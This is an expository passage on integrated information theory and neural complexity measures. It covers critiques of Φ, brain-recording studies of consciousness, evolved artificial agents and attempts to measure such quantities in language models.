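The critique of 2006, by Seth, Eugene Izhikevich, Reeke and Edelman, included a mathematical counterexample. It is a version of the Hopfield network, a standard model in which every neuron receives input from all the others. Here each neuron also receives input from itself, and the state of neuron i is

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ 2ʲ · f(xⱼ(t)), summed over j = 1, 2, …, n

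The function f passes on only the sign of a neuron's state, +1 or −1. Neuron 1 therefore contributes ±2 to every neuron, neuron 2 ±4, neuron 3 ±8, and so on. The last neuron outweighs all the others combined, so it determines every sign. Within two steps all the neurons reach the same value and stay there.

With three neurons, a researcher can measure the effective information from neurons 1 and 2 to neuron 3 by replacing the outputs of the first two with random signs. If neuron 3 starts out positive, there are four equally likely results:

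| Noise from neuron 1 | Noise from neuron 2 | New state of neuron 3 | Its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 6 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 10 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | 14 | +1 |

Each noise pattern produces a different state, so the effective information is 2 bits. Noise from neuron 3 adds 1 bit in the other direction, for a total of 3 bits. The powers of two ensure that each noise pattern produces a different state for any division of any such network. In a network of n neurons, a part with k neurons sends k bits to the other part and receives n − k bits back. Every division therefore gives n bits, so Φ is n.

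Another description of the same network uses only the signs, with vᵢ = f(xᵢ) as the state of each neuron. The network behaves the same way, because its neurons transmit only their signs. But all the neurons that receive the noise now share one of two states, so effective information is at most 1 bit in each direction, and Φ is at most 2 bits however large the network is. In the three-neuron example, Φ is 1 bit, because noise from neurons 1 and 2 never changes a sign.

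Once the network has settled, its C_N is zero because a constant state has no entropy. (Pooling the final states from many random starts would instead give n copies of a single coin flip.) The network is therefore trivial as measured by C_N, but its Φ under the first description can be made arbitrarily large.

Φ depends on what counts as an element and how long a state lasts. Tononi's rule for choosing between descriptions was to use the scale at which Φ is highest. In the brain, he expected groups of neurons about the size of a cortical minicolumn to give higher values than single neurons or whole areas, over tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A tenth of a millisecond is too short for one half of the brain to affect the other, so Φ would be zero. Seth and his co-authors replied that the rule cannot be applied in practice if Φ can grow without limit even in such a simple class of networks.

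This reply doesn't settle the matter for the network itself, because both values are finite for any given n, and Tononi could choose the larger and accept that the network integrates n bits. That result would be odd, since the differences between 2, 6, 10 and 14 all disappear at the next step, which passes on only the sign.

The critique's second example is more damaging. Two strongly coupled oscillators synchronise, and the phase of each is a continuous variable. Dividing the cycle into m equal intervals gives each oscillator an entropy of log₂ m bits, which rises without limit as the intervals shrink. Φ is therefore infinite and does not peak at any scale. The usual substitute for entropy with continuous variables depends on the unit of time and can be zero or negative, and then the correction for size breaks down. Noise in a real system would blur the smallest differences in phase, but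 a researcher would still have to decide what maximally random noise means for a variable without a natural set of states.

Seth and his co-authors acknowledged that C_N also depends on the choice of variables and units. They considered this tolerable because C_N is a descriptive statistic that nobody had proposed as the amount of a subject's experience. A fundamental quantity of that kind should not depend on how the system is described.

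### Later versions of Φ

Tononi and his collaborators have since redefined Φ several times. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) made it depend on the system's current state. For example, an element that switches on only if both of its inputs were on gives more information about those inputs when it is on. Being on rules out three of the four possible inputs and gives 2 bits, while being off rules out only one and gives 0.42 bits. Φ became the information that the whole system generates in this way beyond what its parts generate separately. The next major version, IIT 3.0, included both the past and the future of every subset, so calculating Φ took far more computation.

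By IIT 4.0, the 2023 version, the theory started from properties that its proponents consider true of every experience. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2024) lists them: an experience exists for its subject, is specific, unified and definite, and has a structure. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* translates them into requirements on causes and effects. On the effect side, the measure compares the probability p of the system's most relevant next state with the probability q of the same state after a cut:

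φₑ = p · log₂(p/q), or zero if the cut does not lower the probability

If the intact system makes that state certain and the cut system gives it a probability of one half, φₑ is 1. The theory does a similar calculation for the system's causes and uses the smaller of the two results. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (April 2026) revises this version by adding a term for how differentiated the system's possible states are. The formulas have kept the weakest cut since 2003, but they bear little resemblance to the average over subsets in C_N.

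Other researchers wanted a Φ that they could calculate from recordings. In 2011 Adam Barrett and Seth dropped the injected noise and used the system's spontaneous activity. As *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2022) explains, their version measures how much better the whole predicts its own future than its two parts do separately:

φ = MI(whole now; whole later) − Σ MI(part now; same part later)

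This difference can be negative. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, tested it on two Gaussian elements that influence themselves and each other with a weight of 0.4. With independent noise in each element, φ is 0.09 nats. With a noise correlation of 0.9, φ falls to −0.45 nats, because each part then predicts much of the same thing and the sum counts it twice. Barrett and Seth's second measure adds back the mutual information between the parts, which prevents negative values. But in the same example it rises from 0.21 to 0.86 nats when the noise becomes correlated, so a shared outside signal again raises the measure.

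Mediano and colleagues compared six measures, including causal density, which Seth had developed as an alternative to both C_N and Φ. Causal density measures how much each element's past improves predictions of another's future when the rest of the system is already known. In the two-element network, only causal density and two other measures fell to zero as the noise became perfectly correlated.

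In networks of eight elements, no two measures agreed across all the tests. Four of the six were highest for a one-way ring, in which each element drives only the next. Small-world networks, which have mostly local links and a few long-range ones, are wired more like the brain. But for three of the measures, networks that ranked higher on a small-world index tended to rank lower on integrated information, with a correlation of about −0.4. The networks were small and linear, and Mediano and colleagues considered only divisions into equal halves. Still, the results make it hard to treat the measures as estimates of one underlying quantity, or to assume that they are higher for the cortex-like wiring that Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had in mind in 1994.

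### Complexity and loss of consciousness in brain recordings

Experiments have supported the general idea behind the dynamic core more than any particular formula. Sarasso and colleagues found 182 studies, the earliest from 2005, that used complexity-related measures to study states of consciousness in people. All the studies that compared conscious with unconscious states found higher complexity in the conscious states. Complexity fell in dreamless sleep, under several anaesthetics and during epileptic seizures. It stayed high in REM sleep, when most dreams occur, and under ketamine, which leaves people unresponsive but often dreaming.

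Simpler markers do not follow consciousness as closely. Large slow waves in the EEG usually indicate unconsciousness, but conscious children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have them too, and their EEG complexity remains high. The studies all agree, but researchers may be less likely to publish a complexity measure that failed. The results also do not show whether Edelman or Tononi was right, because both expected complexity to fall in these states.

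Very little of this evidence concerns C_N itself. The measures in the review include the modularity of brain networks, the entropy of signals and the number of distinct activity patterns. Of the 182 studies, 133 used methods that capture both integration and differentiation. The EEG results for C_N and C(X) described earlier came from comparing awake people with their eyes open and closed, and they conflicted on which condition was more complex.

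Most of the studies only observed the brain, so shared inputs could have inflated their estimates of integration. In 23 of the studies, researchers stimulated the cortex directly and recorded the response. The best-known measure based on this method is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Sarasso, Casali and several of their co-authors helped develop. A magnetic pulse activates part of the cortex, an EEG records how the activity spreads, and an algorithm determines how far the resulting pattern can be compressed. A response that stays local or is the same everywhere compresses well and scores low.

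PCI follows the same reasoning as effective information, because activity that spreads from a pulse must result from causal influence. But it uses single pulses instead of injecting noise into every possible part, and it doesn't involve a search for the weakest division or the best subset, so a high PCI is not a measurement of Φ.

Stimulation has also helped explain how a brain can lose complexity while its wiring stays the same. In simulations Tononi described in 2004, a sleeping network responded to every disturbance in much the same way, switching as a whole between activity and silence. Later experiments in people, rodents and slices of cortex found a similar mechanism. In dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, neurons tend to fall silent soon after receiving an input, which interrupts the chain of effects and lowers PCI. The same happens in some unconscious patients with brain injuries,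 and both complexity and consciousness return when these silent periods disappear.

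## What the measure has shown in artificial systems

A researcher who simulates a network can record every element and rerun the simulation with one factor changed, which is impossible with a brain. From 2004, several groups used simulated agents and robots to test whether complexity accompanies successful behaviour. None claimed their systems were conscious.

### Evolved gaze and a robot's camera

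Seth and Edelman (2004), in *Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks*, used evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly select and vary the best performers, to produce networks that kept a simulated eye pointed at a target. Some networks evolved in simple conditions and others in rich ones, where both the surroundings and the simulated head and eye were more complex. The networks from rich conditions behaved more flexibly and robustly and had higher C_N. Richer surroundings may also supply more varied input, which could raise C_N by itself. Seth and Edelman concluded only that complex dynamics "can accompany" adaptive behaviour.

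Sporns and Max Lungarella reversed the procedure in 2006. They selected simulated arms for complexity alone, and the arms evolved the ability to reach.

In *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, Lungarella and Sporns (2006) studied a small humanoid robot whose camera followed a red ball on the end of its own arm. The arm jumped to a new position every ten time steps. In a second condition, the head replayed recorded movements, so it moved as usual but no longer responded to the camera image. Live tracking lowered entropy near the centre of the image and raised mutual information, integration and complexity there. These effects were much weaker with replayed movements.

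The elements in this analysis were pixels, which, like the photodiodes in Tononi's example of a digital camera, do not affect one another. The pixels varied together because the robot kept the ball in view. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour can create structure in sensory data, which is what Lungarella and Sporns wanted to test, but it does not show integration inside the controller. Lungarella and Sporns found similar patterns in the saliency map that directs the robot's gaze, but the robot calculates that map from the same pixels.

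Lungarella and Sporns also measured transfer entropy, which is how much one signal's past improves predictions of another's future. During live tracking, information flowed in both directions between the image and the head movements. Replay largely removed both flows, but movement still had some influence on the image because turning the head shifted the scene. They warned that any measure based on observation alone can give misleading results when signals share a hidden source.

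### Selection and drift in Polyworld

Polyworld is a simulated ecology in which agents see, move, eat, fight and mate under the control of neural networks that learn during their lifetimes. In *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology* (2006), Yaeger and Sporns ran it ten times, each for 10,000 time steps and starting with 90 genetically identical agents. They measured C(X), which takes less computation than C_N and ranks some systems differently, in the ten fittest of the agents that died in each 1,000-step period.

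The number of neurons stayed roughly constant, but the connections became denser and learning became faster. Mutual information between pairs of neurons tended to fall, while the integration of whole networks showed no clear trend. C(X) rose modestly but significantly. This didn't show that natural selection caused the rise, because Yaeger and Sporns had no comparison without selection. Once a population reached 300, the program also removed the agents that scored lowest on a fitness formula written by its designers.

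Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, dropped that formula and added the missing comparison. They ran ten simulations with natural selection for 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations, and recorded every birth and death. They repeated each run with births and deaths at the same moments, but chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. The repeat kept the population history of the original run, but an agent's behaviour had no effect on its survival or reproduction.

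C(X) rose faster under selection than under random drift for roughly the first 4,000 steps. It then levelled off in the selected populations, and the drifting populations overtook them by about step 7,000. The drifting populations' average reached 0.33, compared with 0.275 under selection. Three of the ten selected populations later reached about the same level as the drifting ones, apparently because a better behaviour had spread.

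Yaeger and colleagues concluded that evolution first favoured greater complexity, then held it steady once the agents had a good enough solution. The paired runs support this, although the statistical threshold they used, a t value of 1.833, gives a 5% error rate only when testing for a difference in one direction. They reported differences in both directions, which makes the error rate 10%. Their broader suggestion that the evolution of complexity is "entirely driven" at the scale of species needs more evidence than one simple world can provide.

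The drifting populations also give a reason not to use C(X) as a sign of ability. Their agents scored higher than the adapted ones, although nothing had selected them for finding food or mates. When Yaeger and colleagues selected directly for complexity, C(X) rose to about 0.9, but the agents only spun around. The researchers suspected that spinning maximised the entropy and mutual information of the visual input. They attributed the difference from the reaching arms to the behaviours and sensory inputs available in each case. Selecting for complexity can thus produce useful behaviour, but only if such behaviour is a good way to raise C(X) with the given body and surroundings.

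Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They evolved simple agents over tens of thousands of generations to cross a maze quickly, and calculated four information measures for the agents' networks. The minimum complexity rose with fitness. An agent needed some minimum complexity to perform well, but could have more without performing better. That pattern is compatible with Polyworld, where selection raised C(X) early on but random drift later raised it further. It also resembles Edelman's view that complexity is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, although the outcome here is speed through a maze.

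A more recent experiment shows how much a suitable baseline can change the interpretation. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, evolved networks that learned to find edible food while the colours of edible and poisonous items changed with the seasons. Their measure of "neural complexity" is not C_N. It divides the smaller of two properties of the wiring by the larger:

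N_C = min(M, E) / max(M, E)

M is modularity, or how far the network divides into densely connected groups, and E is global efficiency, which is high when short paths link the nodes. Heesom-Green and colleagues chose this ratio because calculating C_N exactly is impractical above about 20 nodes. But the ratio measures only how close M and E are to being equal, so a network scores 1 if both values are 0.05 but only 0.67 if they are 0.9 and 0.6.

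N_C rose over the generations, as it would if the task favoured balanced wiring. The researchers then assigned fitness at random, so that success at the task no longer mattered. The resulting networks had much the same range of N_C as task-driven networks of the same size. The researchers concluded that the structure was probably a by-product of network size and the mutation settings.

### Tests on language models

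The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists "No agreed measure" for consciousness in language models. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have calculated C_N for a trained language model, but several have used related quantities.

Li (2025), in *Can "consciousness" be observed from large language model (LLM) internal states?*, applied IIT 3.0 and 4.0 to sequences of a model's internal representations. The data came from theory-of-mind tests, which assess reasoning about what other people know and believe. Li examined whether Φ and related quantities reflected differences in test performance, and compared them with a measure of the representations that is unrelated to consciousness. Li found no statistically significant signs of the "consciousness" phenomena under study. The analysis covered patterns in the representations and did not measure the Φ of a physical machine.

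Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, calculated a different index, Ψ′, in GPT-2-medium, a small and early language model. Half of the index comes from the Hurst exponent, which measures how long fluctuations persist. This half is highest when the exponent is near 0.7, a value typical of recordings from awake brains. The other half is metastability, which is how much synchrony between units varies over time. Ugail and Howard standardised both halves across all their trials, so a Ψ′ of zero is the average for the experiment and has no meaning outside it.

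They recorded 15 texts of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) in each of five conditions:

| Condition | Mean Ψ′ |
|---|---|
| Prompts that call for structured reasoning | 0.411 |
| Prompts that ask for repetition | −0.575 |
| Reasoning prompts, with highly random word choice | −0.194 |
| Reasoning prompts, with 48 attention heads removed | 0.167 |
| Reasoning prompts, with noise added to some weights | 0.191 |

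Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. Of the four comparisons with structured reasoning, only the one with highly random word choice remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The published means and standard errors for reasoning and repetition imply a t value of about 7.9, but the reported value is 2.48.

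The two damaged conditions have a further problem, because Ugail and Howard damaged blocks 20 to 23 of the network but recorded from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Signals in GPT-2 pass from lower blocks to higher ones, so the damage could affect the recorded blocks only by changing the words the model produced, which became its next input. Any difference in Ψ′ between the damaged and intact models therefore came from the text. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the damage acted indirectly and that their conditions mix several factors. They state that Ψ′ does not measure consciousness or subjective experience.

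In *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. They measured the overall magnitude of each attention head's output at each token and analysed the heads in pairs. They used integrated information decomposition, which splits the information that two heads carry about their joint state at the next token into 16 parts. Zhang and colleagues interpret information that remains synergistic from one token to the next as a sign of abstract reasoning, and information that remains redundant as memory. Heads in the middle layers were more synergistic, and removing synergistic components severely reduced performance.

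The removals show that these components matter for the task. The synergy values are harder to interpret because of how the method defines redundancy. If two independent coins each keep their state from one step to the next, each carries 1 bit about its own future and none about the other's. Zhang and colleagues' formulas nevertheless assign 2 bits to the part they interpret as abstract reasoning, and negative values elsewhere keep the total at 2 bits. Two heads can therefore have a high value without interacting. The quantity is neither C_N nor Φ, despite the method's name.

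The effect of removing components is not a substitute for Φ either. Measuring how much GPT-2's perplexity rises when attention heads are removed shows how much those heads contribute to text prediction, since higher perplexity means worse prediction. But under IIT 3.0 and later, any network in which signals travel only one way has a Φ of zero, even though damaging it can ruin its predictions.

### How to check a machine's score

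The choice of elements is as important for a language model as for a brain. GPT-2-medium has 24 blocks, 384 attention heads in total and 1,024 channels in each block, and any of these could serve as elements. One can infer little about the channels from a score for the heads. Reducing a head's output to its magnitude also discards its direction, which carries much of the information the head passes on.

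The score depends on both the model and its inputs. A language model with fixed weights gives the same activations every time it processes the same text, apart from small numerical differences. If a researcher repeated one text and looked at the same token each time, the activations would have no entropy and C_N would be zero. A positive score comes from variation across tokens and texts, so two models are comparable only if they process the same material. The choice of time steps also matters, because each block calculates its output from the block below. Comparing blocks at the same token captures this direct dependence, while comparing them across tokens also captures patterns in the text.

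The formula and the amount of data can determine the result regardless of the model. Like the 20 coins observed 1,000 times, thousands of units recorded at 1,000 tokens will look highly coordinated if a researcher estimates their entropies by counting joint states. C(X) will probably be about 10 bits, however well the network reasons. The Gaussian formula is undefined for 1,024 channels recorded at only 256 tokens, because it takes the logarithm of the covariance matrix's determinant, which is zero.

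A baseline can reveal such artefacts. Shuffling each unit's activity in time, independently of the others, removes the coordination between units but keeps each unit's distribution of values, so any score that remains comes from the estimation method. Shuffling also destroys the persistence of each signal, however, so shifting whole signals relative to one another is often a fairer comparison. Researchers can also run the same text through a network with random, untrained weights to see how much of the score comes from the architecture and the input instead of from training. The lockstep runs in Polyworld and the random fitness values used by Heesom-Green and colleagues served a similar purpose.

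Neither baseline rules out shared input, because many trained units can respond to the same feature of a text without affecting one another. For example, two heads that both react to question marks will appear coordinated. To separate shared input from influence, a researcher has to change one unit's activity while keeping the text fixed, and see which other units respond. This is much easier in software than in a brain. With enough computing time, a researcher could inject random noise into half of a small network, as effective information requires.

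### Software and the machine that runs it

According to IIT's proponents, even a calculation with injected noise would not give the Φ of the computer, because Φ belongs to physical components that affect one another. When a language model runs on an ordinary processor, the activations of its artificial neurons and the connections between them are numbers stored in memory, and the same circuits calculate many neurons in turn. A diagram of which neurons influence one another in the model therefore does not show which transistors influence one another in the machine.

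In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay and colleagues, including Tononi, compared a small network of on–off units with a basic computer, built from the same kind of units, that simulated the network exactly. The two were functionally equivalent, but the IIT analysis did not assign them the same experience. This held whatever function the network performed. By the same reasoning, a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in their brain, without having that person's experience.

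The argument resembles Tononi's earlier prediction about a brain with blocked synapses, because in both cases the activity is the same but the physical causes differ. A model with the same activations has the same C_N whether it runs on one processor, a thousand, or a chip with a separate physical circuit for every neuron, but its Φ could differ. If IIT is right, a Φ value calculated from a model's representations, whether low or high, does not show whether the computer is conscious, and neither does a null result like Li's.

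Computational functionalists reject the premise because they hold that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, however the circuits are physically arranged. The example from Findlay and colleagues cannot refute this view, because it relies on IIT to determine what each system experiences.
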